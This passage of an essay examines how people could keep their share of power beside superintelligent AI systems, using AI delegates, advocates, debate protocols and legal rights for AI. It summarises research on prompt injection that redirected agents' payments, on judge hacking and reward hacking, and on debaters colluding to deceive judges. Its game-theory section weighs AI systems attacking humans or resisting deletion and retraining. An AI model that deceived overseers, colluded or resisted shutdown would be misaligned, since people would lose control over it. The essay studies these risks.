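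The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar argument in reply to the paper on gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues. He argued that AI could make good representation so cheap that owners of capital could expect to keep their share of it without coordinating with one another. He assumed that everyone had a loyal and vastly superintelligent representative and was safe from weapons such as engineered diseases. Greenblatt accepted that wealth might be extremely unequal among humans and that some power might shift from individuals to states. He expected unrestrained industry to boil the oceans, but thought that protecting people would be fairly cheap, especially if some of them became software.

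His argument also requires people to save. Suppose the people own 40 per cent of the territory's wealth and earn the same return on it as A, B and C. If they spend 3 per cent of their wealth each year while the systems reinvest everything, their share falls to about 27 per cent after 20 years and 13 per cent after 50. As they grew richer, they could slow this decline by spending a smaller percentage of their wealth on the same standard of living.

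### Delegates for companies and states

Jan Kulveit (2025) objects in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* that individuals wouldn't be the only ones with AI representatives. For illustration, he imagines that individual humans now have 60 per cent of the world's capacity to pursue goals, while companies and states have 20 per cent each. Individuals would gain if they alone had representatives, but Kulveit finds it strange to expect companies and states to go without. If everyone has them, those who can pay for more computing power will have much more capable ones.

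Large companies can already hire better lawyers than most people can. Kulveit thinks AI would widen this gap, because companies are currently limited to human intelligence. Someone who sues a large company now faces, at worst, the cleverest people it can find. With AI, that person's cheap AI delegate might face a much newer model running on far more hardware, and Kulveit expects the cheaper delegate would lose.

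Individuals' delegates would also find it harder to work together than a company's would. A company can design a thousand AI systems to share information and follow one plan, whereas the delegates of a thousand people serve owners with different aims. Kulveit thinks individuals could therefore lose ground even if companies' delegates were only more numerous than theirs, not more capable.

He would still rather people had delegates than not, but he thinks people also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. He also admits it is unclear how differences in ability affect the agreements that parties can reach.

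The dispute is largely about whether a delegate can be good enough that a more capable opponent gains no advantage over it. Two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much cleverer, whereas the stronger player usually wins at chess. If bargaining resembles noughts and crosses, a cheap delegate could protect Marta from A. Dividing 100 gigawatts between a few parties may leave fairly little room for cleverness. But A can also invent new contracts and technologies, and its advantage in doing so might have no obvious limit.

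### Millions of small bargains

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier is more hopeful that separate people could work together. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle disputes over harms such as pollution privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Bargaining is usually expensive and difficult because people have to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier expects AI agents to remove most of these costs, perhaps reducing $10,000 in legal fees to pennies.

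In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent finds that the price of entering a street is high because a child with asthma lives there, and works out whether to pay the residents or take another route. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting a factory's emissions. If that worked, it would answer much of Kulveit's worry about coordination.

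Suppose A wants to run a noisy cooling plant near 10,000 homes. The plant is worth $3 million a year to A, and the noise costs each household $200 a year, or $2 million in total. No household would pay a lawyer $10,000 to prevent a loss of $200. But if the households have a legal right to quiet and have cheap agents to defend it, they can jointly ask A for $2.5 million a year in exchange for accepting the noise. If A agrees, each side gains $500,000 a year.

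A better agent could win more of that gain for A. If it worked out the lowest price each household would accept, it could offer each one a few cents more than $200 and keep nearly all of the $1 million for A. The households would lose more if the law gave A the right to make noise. They would then have to pay A to stop, but they wouldn't pay more than $2 million to prevent something worth $3 million to A, so the plant would run and they would get nothing.

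Krier agrees that these starting rights matter. He calls them a constitutional choice because they affect who ends up richer. He notes that a poor farmer might accept a low price from a factory for a right just because the farmer needs cash. He would start with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democratic politics change them.

To limit inequality between agents, Krier suggests giving everyone either credits for computing power or a basic agent, much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. He expects agents to become cheap, and compares them to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a phone works just as well after someone else buys a better one, while a negotiator may do worse against a more capable opponent. AI systems could also differ in ability much more than human lawyers do, so a market in everything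 might favour whoever had the best agent. That agent might even find ways to cheat the payment systems that the bargains depend on.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to make searching and bargaining easier. They warn of new problems, including congestion and opaque pricing, and say the overall effect on welfare is an open question.

### What each side gets without a deal

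The mathematician John Nash published the standard model of bargaining between two parties in 1950. In this model, a party's *disagreement point* is what it gets if bargaining fails. Nash wanted a rule that would leave no possible gain unused and treat parties in identical positions equally. The result also shouldn't depend on the units that measure each party's benefit, or change when the parties lose an option they wouldn't have chosen anyway. He proved that only one rule meets these conditions. It picks the deal that maximises

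(people's result − people's disagreement point) × (AI's result − AI's disagreement point)

If the parties are dividing a fixed total and value every unit equally, each gets its disagreement point plus half of whatever is left.

A, B and C can be treated as one party that bargains with the people over the territory's 100 gigawatts, which count as a total of 1. If talks fail, the systems can still run their own plants and get 0.6, but the public grid shuts down and the people get 0. A deal would save the other 0.4, which the two sides split equally, so the people get 0.2 and the systems get 0.8. If the law guarantees the people at least 0.3 even when talks fail, only 0.1 depends on a deal, and the people get 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35.

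Nash's rule splits the gain from a deal equally, but a more skilful party might win more than half. With different levels of skill, the people would get the following amounts in gigawatts:

| People's share of the gain | No floor | Floor of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 |
| A quarter | 10 | 32.5 |
| Half | 20 | 35 |
| Three-quarters | 30 | 37.5 |
| All | 40 | 40 |

In this example, the floor matters more than bargaining skill. A representative with the floor gets 30 gigawatts even if it wins nothing in the talks. Without the floor, it would have to win three-quarters of the gain in talks with three superintelligences to do as well.

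A floor also keeps people from accepting a small share out of desperation. The first few gigawatts, which keep hospitals open, matter more to them than the last few, which heat swimming pools. If their benefit rises with the square root of their supply, Nash's rule gives them only 13.3 gigawatts without a floor, because they have more to fear from failed negotiations than the systems do. With the floor they get 34.9 gigawatts, almost as much as if they valued every gigawatt equally.

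The floor matters less relative to the representative's skill when an agreement would create much more wealth. Suppose cooperation would raise the total to 1,000 gigawatts, while the disagreement points stayed at 30 for the people and 60 for the systems. A representative that won half the gain would get the people 485 gigawatts, and one that won a quarter would get them 257.5. Removing the floor would reduce their share by only 15 gigawatts in the first case and 22.5 in the second. The floor would still keep the hospitals open if talks failed, but skill would determine most of the people's share of a fast-growing economy. A floor that rose with total output would help more.

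These sums also assume that the guarantee survives a breakdown in talks, even though the other side might be strong enough to ignore it.

### Experiments with unequal agents

In Project Deal, an experiment in which Claude agents traded Anthropic employees' belongings on their behalf, the company secretly tested what happens to people with weaker agents. The 69 participants took part in four versions of the market at once, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

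In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For items that sold more than once across the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences were large relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

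The people who lost out didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance.

The participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, so they may not have cared much about a few dollars. But they saw all four sets of results before they answered. Marta would see only the deal her delegate had made, so she couldn't compare it with the one a better delegate would have got her.

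*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated sales of cars, electronics and homes between AI agents. When a weaker model replaced one of two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, it paid 1 to 2 per cent more as a buyer or accepted 7 to 14 per cent less as a seller. The comparison uses only 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed, and all of these models are now old.

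Some of the weaker agents also ignored their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over its buyer's budget in nearly 12 per cent of cases, compared with under 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Other agents told the seller they had a generous budget and then paid more than the list price.

General ability doesn't fully explain which AI model gets the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI models, in which the buyer knew more than the seller about demand for a product. When a strong and a weak model from the same company bargained, reversing their roles changed the buyer's share of the gains by about 17 percentage points. When the models came from different companies, ability was a poor guide to the outcome. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to the best models from Google and OpenAI.

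How much each side lost by waiting made a bigger difference. When each extra round reduced the deal's value by 10 per cent for the buyer and 60 per cent for the seller, the buyer got about 67 per cent of the gains. When Liang and Xu swapped these rates, the buyer got about 26 per cent. Losses from delay aren't the same as a disagreement point, but both results suggest that a strong position can matter more than skill. People would be in a weak position if they needed a power contract before January and A could wait until spring.

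The models did share more evenly than theory predicts for fully rational players. When the buyer is impatient and the seller is patient, theory predicts that the buyer will get about 13 per cent, but buyers in the main experiment got 40 per cent. Liang and Xu can't say what in the models' training causes such habits, so it would be unwise to rely on a superintelligence having them.

They also found that when the least capable models bargained, 19.2 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal that lost money for one side, compared with none for the most capable models. A simple program could prevent such deals by checking each one before an agent signed it and rejecting any that left the agent's owner worse off than no deal. This would be harder for a 60,000-page contract, where most of the difficulty is in working out whether the people represented would be worse off.

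Faster parties might have an advantage too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents bought from the agents of restaurants and contractors. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and a first offer was typically 10 to 30 times as likely to be chosen as a later one. If the people's delegates also favoured first offers, a system that thought thousands of times faster than its competitors could win by always making the first offer.

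The same experiment included dishonest businesses that invented awards or hid instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much easier to fool, and hidden instructions often made them send every payment to the dishonest business. A person with a weaker delegate might therefore lose money through fraud as well as poor bargaining.

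Giving everyone the same model wouldn't make their results equal. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly, partly because some people were better at telling an agent what they wanted. The tone of the instructions may matter less. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once the researchers accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

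People would probably still do better with delegates than without them. According to *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5 matched or outperformed business-school students who had taken a semester of negotiation training. Extra software built around the models improved weaker ones a lot and the strongest ones only a little. This is some evidence that cheap delegates can become good enough, at least for the kind of negotiation that business schools teach. But the gap in ability between Marta's delegate and A might be larger than any in these experiments.

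### Making the sides more equal

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) attributes the problem to unequal access to agents and to differences in their quality and number. Krier's proposal to give everyone a basic agent would mainly improve access. Some parties would still have better agents and could run more of them.

The people could pool their money to pay for a better representative. If ten million people each contributed $10 a month, they could spend $1.2 billion a year on one negotiator instead of buying ten million cheap ones. They would also no longer need to get separate delegates to cooperate. However, A could probably still outspend them, since it runs the data centres, and it would again have only one representative to mislead.

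Another proposal is to give agents credentials that let them deal only with others of similar ability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses this remedy and says a solution is unlikely to be easy. It also argues that agents could reduce some existing inequalities, such as the power online platforms have over their users. Matching might work well when Marta buys a bicycle, because the shop could use an agent like hers, but it wouldn't work if she bargained with A itself, unless she could find a representative as capable as A.

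Rules could also limit which agents and tools the parties may use. Madmon and Tennenholtz show in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that a free choice of agents can leave both sides worse off. In their example, two parties each choose between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. Each party does best with the cheap model, and the second also gains by adding the tool, so both get a payoff of 3.90. If both had used strong models and no tool, the first would have got 3.91 and the second 4.23.

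Banning the tool doesn't lead to that better result, because both parties still choose cheap models, but it raises their combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. The second party would have a reason to oppose the ban, because its payoff falls from 3.90 to 3.85. A would have a similar reason to oppose any limit on its abilities, and in the territory such a limit might need A's consent.

The people could instead hire one of the three systems to represent them. C is as capable as B, and might agree to bargain with B over a new mine in return for a promise of more forest. It would probably represent them well in those talks, because it doesn't want the mine either. But C would like everyone to use less land, so the people would need someone else to defend their 70,000 square kilometres.

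## AI advocates that argue for human interests

If the people can't find a negotiator they trust with their land, they could use an AI advocate that has no power to sign agreements. It would argue their case before the council or a court, which would then decide. Marta's delegate could give up the upper valleys by misreading her once, whereas an advocate that misread her would only argue her case badly, and others could correct the mistake before anything happened. However, the council or court could still reject an advocate's argument when it was right.

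### Appointing and equipping an advocate

If the council appointed the advocate, A, B and C could choose one that never found anything wrong. If the people chose it, they might pick the most charming candidate, so they could first test the candidates by hiding flaws in old contracts and counting how many each one found. The winner should be free to say that a bill is harmless, because the council would soon ignore an advocate that objected to all 300 bills a week.

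An advocate can expose only what it can see, so in a dispute over groundwater it would need B's pumping records. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) consider letting each side in an argument see the other's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it works. They think this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. B could reasonably object that its business secrets would leak. The advocate might therefore have to report what mattered to the case and erase the rest from its memory, like the digital inspector that Bostrom and Shulman propose for private computers.

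The advocate might also have a right to delay a bill. If it ran as fast as A, it could prepare objections in seconds, so the delay would mainly help the humans who had to consider them. An advocate that could delay every bill could stop parliament from working, so it might be limited to ten delays a year. A right to a reply would take less time. The council would have to answer each objection before voting, in no more than a few pages, because without a limit A could reply with another 60,000.

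Krier compares his basic agents to public defenders, who are also a model for how to pay for AI advocates. Many public defenders in the United States have too many cases to prepare each one properly, so a right to an advocate may be of little use without a right to resources. Irving and colleagues give another reason to match the two sides in strength: a much stronger side may be able to lie in ways the other can't refute.

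In an experiment, researchers can match the two sides by using two copies of one model. In the territory, the law could make each AI system pay for the advocate to use as much computing power on a case as the system did. If A, B and C each spent 10 megawatts arguing for the same bill, the advocate would need 30 megawatts. A could hide some of its effort in its ordinary work, so it might be easier to give the advocate a fixed share of the territory's computing power. The advocate would also need a model about as capable as A, since extra computing power can't always make up for a weaker model.

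### How a debate between AI systems works

Debate is the best-studied form of AI advocacy. In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, two AI systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. Developers would train the systems by having them play many times. Irving and colleagues hope that honesty becomes the winning strategy because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

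For example, A tells the council that the power contract protects hospitals. The advocate answers that a clause on page 31,000 suspends the protection in cold weather. A replies that a clause on page 412 exempts hospitals from the suspension. The advocate points out that the exemption covers only hospitals with more than 500 beds, and the territory has just two of those. Nobody on the council has read the contract, but anyone can check page 412. The debate stays short because each side pursues only the point it thinks its opponent can't answer.

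Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. The judge is modeled as a computer that can do only quick calculations. If a single AI system presents answers, the judge can settle any question in NP, the class of questions whose answers come with a proof it can check quickly. If two systems debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE. This class is almost certainly much larger and contains every question that a computer with a moderate amount of memory could answer given unlimited time.

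For example, suppose a judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but has to decide how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. One system gives the total and the number of primes in each half of the range. If the halves add up to a wrong total, at least one of them must be wrong, and the opposing system points out which. The first system then divides that half in the same way. After 40 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests it.

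The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues treat it only as an analogy. In their much simpler experiment, an AI judge saw six pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest system and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to commit to one false answer at the start, and 74.4 per cent if it didn't. A council could apply the same rule by making A state at the start exactly what its contract does.

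Debate also depends on the two sides remaining opponents, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument so long that neither debater could find the mistake, even when both knew the conclusion was false.

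Their simplest example is a huge number that both debaters know isn't prime, though neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below a certain value and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. Flaws are even harder to find in long arguments. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 100 steps at random will find the flaw only one time in a hundred. The rest of the time, the argument will look sound. In the territory, the advocate might know from simulations that the contract leads to blackouts but not know which of its 60,000 pages causes them.

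Barnes and Christiano did find remedies for some other tricks. To catch a debater that changes what it claims to have meant by an earlier statement, they propose saving a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. Because the copy has no access to what was said in between, it can't adjust its answers to fit.

Theorists have since tried to design debates that an honest side can win without impossible amounts of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes one in which the side with the correct answer can expect the higher score even if its computing time is limited. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form that humans could check. For A's contract, that argument might take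 far more than 60,000 pages.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the side making a claim, the *prover*, to find the flaw instead of its opponent. The prover divides its claim into smaller ones, an *estimator* states how likely each is to be true, and the prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If neither side can find the mistake in a long argument, the estimator can give many of the steps low probabilities, and the prover loses because it can't show that any particular one is unreasonable. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, which is another reason to fund the advocate well.

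This method also rejects some true claims, because an argument that depends on every step being exactly right loses even when every step is right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes this restriction explicit in its protocol, where the prover's opponent either disputes one of the smaller claims or shows that the argument is too fragile.

Suppose B claims that a new mine won't harm drinking water, and the council will believe this if most of 99 studies are sound and found no harm. B says that 66 of them qualify. If B's conclusion is false, no more than 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are bad. An advocate that checks ten of the 66 at random will find a bad one about 96 per cent of the time. But if B says that only 50 studies qualify, one bad study is enough to overturn its conclusion, and the advocate might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore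 lets the advocate object that B's conclusion is too fragile, in which case B loses.

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question of this kind, whereas the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantees this only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better on these problems without using some knowledge of how people make judgments.

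Both protocols favour whoever opposes a claim that nobody can check. This helps the people if A has to prove that its contract is safe, but would hurt them if they had to prove that it was dangerous. If A had to prove safety, it would have a reason to add backup supplies, so that no single bad page could close a hospital. The burden of proof should therefore fall on whoever wants to change the present shares, though this would make bad shares harder to correct.

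### Experiments with weaker judges

Early experiments mostly compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), studies from 2023 and 2024 found that human and AI judges were more accurate with a debate than with an adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, so part of the gain may have come from debaters quoting the text.

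Recent studies have tested whether debate can correct beliefs that people already hold. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 helped people more than a single adviser did, but the gain was largest for those who already held mainstream beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people and several AI models as judges of questions about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, and the judges chose one.

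| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Individual people | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, voting with weight for confidence | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One adviser | 84% | 77% |

The single adviser made people more confident but not more accurate. Debate did make them more accurate, though 58 per cent accuracy is only slightly better than random guessing. Voting improved accuracy further, but group discussion after the debate did not. The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy after debates may have been due to chance.

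When AI judges discussed a case among themselves, those in the minority on some panels abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges gave up a right answer 17 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 9 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 28 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues had instructed these judges to start with true or false beliefs, so the results may partly reflect how the models follow instructions.

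*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps weaker AI models judge whether stronger ones have solved programming problems and grid puzzles correctly. Adding a critic raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge often summarised the critic's objections without checking them. Where critics helped, nearly all the benefit came from their first message. The people's advocate may therefore need only one good objection, provided the council checks it.

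A system trained repeatedly against the same judge can learn that judge's weaknesses. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on maths problems and rewarded them for convincing an AI judge. In one case, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 per cent. With a larger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47 to 58 per cent and accuracy didn't fall.

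A critic can limit how far a model learns to fool its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without a critic and then fell as the model learned to fool the judge, but with a critic it peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that level. When the critic had no word limit, however, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every case because the judge favoured length. An advocate trained this way could win arguments for the people even when it was wrong, and so could A.

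### Who should judge

Human judges share the human interests being argued for, but they may not be able to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, where the judge must check a single logical step without knowing what most of its words mean. They expect readers to find this uncomfortable, and say that only experiments can show whether humans judge well enough. Human judges also have biases. *Man and machine* (2026) lists evidence that jurors and professional judges favour what they already believe, rely too much on the first number they hear and treat outsiders differently. If a human jury treated AI systems as outsiders, B could fairly complain about its verdicts.

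AI judges are often more accurate than human judges. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges with human-like profiles were right 78.5 per cent of the time after debates, compared with 70.1 per cent for people. But in the territory, the most capable judges are also parties to the disputes. A wrote the power contract, so it can't judge a dispute about it. C has little interest in power and might judge that dispute fairly, but it would gain if the people lost land to forests. A panel of all three systems would offer the people little protection whenever the systems could divide the gains among themselves.

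The people could build their own AI judge. It would probably be less capable than A, and A could rehearse against it millions of times before the hearing if A obtained a copy. The territory could make this harder by choosing the judge at random from several different models on the day of the hearing. A human jury drawn that morning would also be harder to rehearse against, unless A could simulate people well enough.

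Weak judges might do better if the two sides cooperated. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers settled their differences step by step instead of debating. The weakest judge did about 6 per cent better than with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse. The method suits two advisers that both aim for the right answer, so it would be risky if one of them were B, which aims to get the valleys.

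For the power contract, the best choice is probably a human jury that votes without discussing the case, with C available to explain technical points. Carro and colleagues found that the most confident people were right about 75 per cent of the time, so the jury could postpone a decision when few of its members were sure. In land disputes, someone other than C would have to explain the technical points.

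### Disputes of fact and conflicts of interest

All these experiments used questions with a correct answer. Whether B's pumping will dry up the people's wells is such a question, and a good advocate could win the argument with B's own records. But B might agree that the wells will run dry and want the mine anyway. If A and C have accepted a share of the profits, they will vote for the mine too, and the advocate can't refute them because they haven't said anything false.

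Bostrom and Shulman expect that better information could shift politics away from disputes about facts and toward conflicts of value and interest. That would make advocates less useful over time in a council where the people can always be outvoted three to one. An advocate could still look for allies, for instance by showing C that the mine would also drain a wetland C had spent years restoring. It could also propose a different site that gave B nearly as much ore. But these arguments work only when another member's interests happen to match the people's.

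Advocacy protects people more reliably when a rule states what must follow once certain facts are proven. If the people had a constitutional right to clean water, for example, the advocate would only have to prove that B's pumping had emptied their wells, and a court could then rule against B without weighing the wells against B's profits. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that trustworthy AI systems could settle factual disputes neutrally, which would allow some treaties that now fail because nobody can tell objectively what counts as a breach. Even with the facts settled, B would still need a reason to obey the court.

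## Why powerful AI systems would keep the arrangement

Seats, vetoes, delegates and advocates all depend on A, B and C honouring the outcome, just as the court depends on B obeying it. A sceptic might argue that representatives are either unnecessary, because systems that care about people will look after them anyway, or ineffective, because nobody can make systems that don't care respect a representative.

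### If the systems care about people

Suppose A's only goal is to make people's lives better. It plans a reservoir that would end the January blackouts but flood one village. A can estimate the value of the houses from public records, but it may have no record that most villagers would rather put up with blackouts than move their parents' graves. A representative of the village could tell A this before work began.

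This reason for representation gets weaker as A gets better at predicting what people want. But even if A could predict this perfectly, it would still have to decide what to do when the city wants the reservoir and the village doesn't. Harsanyi's theorem leaves open how much weight each group should get, and A couldn't settle that just by being kind. The systems could also disagree about what people need most. If A thinks it's cheap power and C thinks it's clean rivers, each could spend years undoing the other's work while trying to help the same people.

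People would also find it hard to tell a caring system from one that was waiting until it had more power. A human veto causes a few delays if A does care, and if it doesn't, people at least get a warning when A first ignores the veto.

### If they don't care

A system that cares nothing for people might still leave them alone if it would lose too much by attacking them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and leave the rest to the winner. If each side is equally likely to win, each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that.

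The same calculation works when one side is stronger. If the systems would win with probability *p*, and the fight would destroy a fraction *d* of everything, attacking gives them *p*(1 − *d*) on average. They do better to leave people alone as long as people hold less than

1 − *p*(1 − *d*)

of the total.

| Systems' chance of winning | Share destroyed | Most that people can hold before an attack pays |
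|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 20.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The people have 40 per cent of the territory's power. That share would be safe from an evenly matched opponent but not from one with a 90 per cent chance of winning. If people gave up power until their share was small enough to be safe, the systems would become stronger and the safe share would shrink again. People therefore need the systems to have a reason for peace that lasts as the systems grow stronger.

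### Trade between humans and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein think that trade could supply this reason. They start with a game in which humans and an AI system can each attack or ignore the other. To attack is to try to put the other side permanently out of action, so for humans it includes switching the system off or retraining it. The payoffs are as follows:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
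|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better either way. Humans face the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 although both could have had 3,000 by ignoring each other.

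The numbers are illustrative, but Salib and Goldstein argue that current law makes this kind of game likely. AI systems are property, so a company can delete a system that shares 40 per cent of its goals and replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. Threatening to punish a system for resisting does little to deter it, because it already expects the company to switch it off.

In the model, giving an AI system a right not to be deleted can make it worthwhile for the AI to obey while humans exploit it, with 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for humans, but this remedy is unreliable. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there isn't enough to satisfy both. Humans also give something up by granting the right, so the AI has grounds to suspect that they will take it away.

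Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm, as corporations can. A system could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and go to court if the buyer didn't provide that time. Courts couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because the courts themselves might not survive a breach, but they could enforce thousands of small sales. In the model, each sale is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 sales, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

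Mutual attack remains possible because a party that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking too. The more future trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a party must be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will stay peaceful for peace to be the better choice. If trade is worth 10,000, the party needs to be only about 17 per cent sure. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while humans could still exploit AI systems safely, because giving up that advantage would show that humans meant to cooperate.

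In the model, a sale in the distant future is also worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later sales would generally just mean that peace required more of them, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each sale is worth 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300 in total. The total is much higher if trade is frequent. With a discount of 5 per cent a year, one sale a year is worth 60, while a thousand sales a year are worth about 58,000.

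A known end date for trade would be worse. If A knew that people would have nothing to sell after 2060, it would have little to lose by attacking them that year. People would foresee this and attack in 2059. A would foresee that and attack earlier still, and the same reasoning, repeated, would lead to an attack today.

### What people could sell

Salib and Goldstein argue that people may have something to sell even after AI systems can do every job better. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare a tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 of legal work. It makes sense for the lawyer to hire a slower accountant who charges $300. An AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might likewise hire people to maintain its computers, because any chip it used to control a repair robot would be unavailable for finding primes.

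This works if the AI is short of chips, which people don't need to live. If it is short of energy, Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have an incentive to "let humans starve in the dark". In the territory, A is short of power and B is short of land. Each person uses 4 kilowatts. If a robot could do Marta's job with 1 kilowatt, A would never pay her more than the price of 1 kilowatt, and she couldn't live on that as she does now. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would end the energy shortage by inventing new sources, but B might still want the land.

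The main argument applies only to systems of "moderate power", which are roughly as capable as humans, within a wide margin. A much stronger system, which could win a war with almost no losses and had no use for trade, would attack whether or not it had rights. Some superintelligences might still fall short of that level, because a system would need to be extremely powerful to risk nothing in a war and gain nothing from trade.

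A system might use its earnings to reach that level, so Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they would have to report how they used their computing power. Fines would depend on how much a breach helped a system escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. A system that owns property has something to lose, but a court also has to know which system to fine. Arbel and colleagues hope to solve this problem with algorithmic corporations.

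Humans could also ensure that AI systems would lose a lot by going to war. Salib and Goldstein raise the possibility of a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack, which would hurt AI systems more than people. The device wouldn't have to work every time to make an attack less attractive.

There is some evidence that trade promotes peace between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases each side could hurt the other, and neither was about to run out of things to sell.

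### The fear of being next

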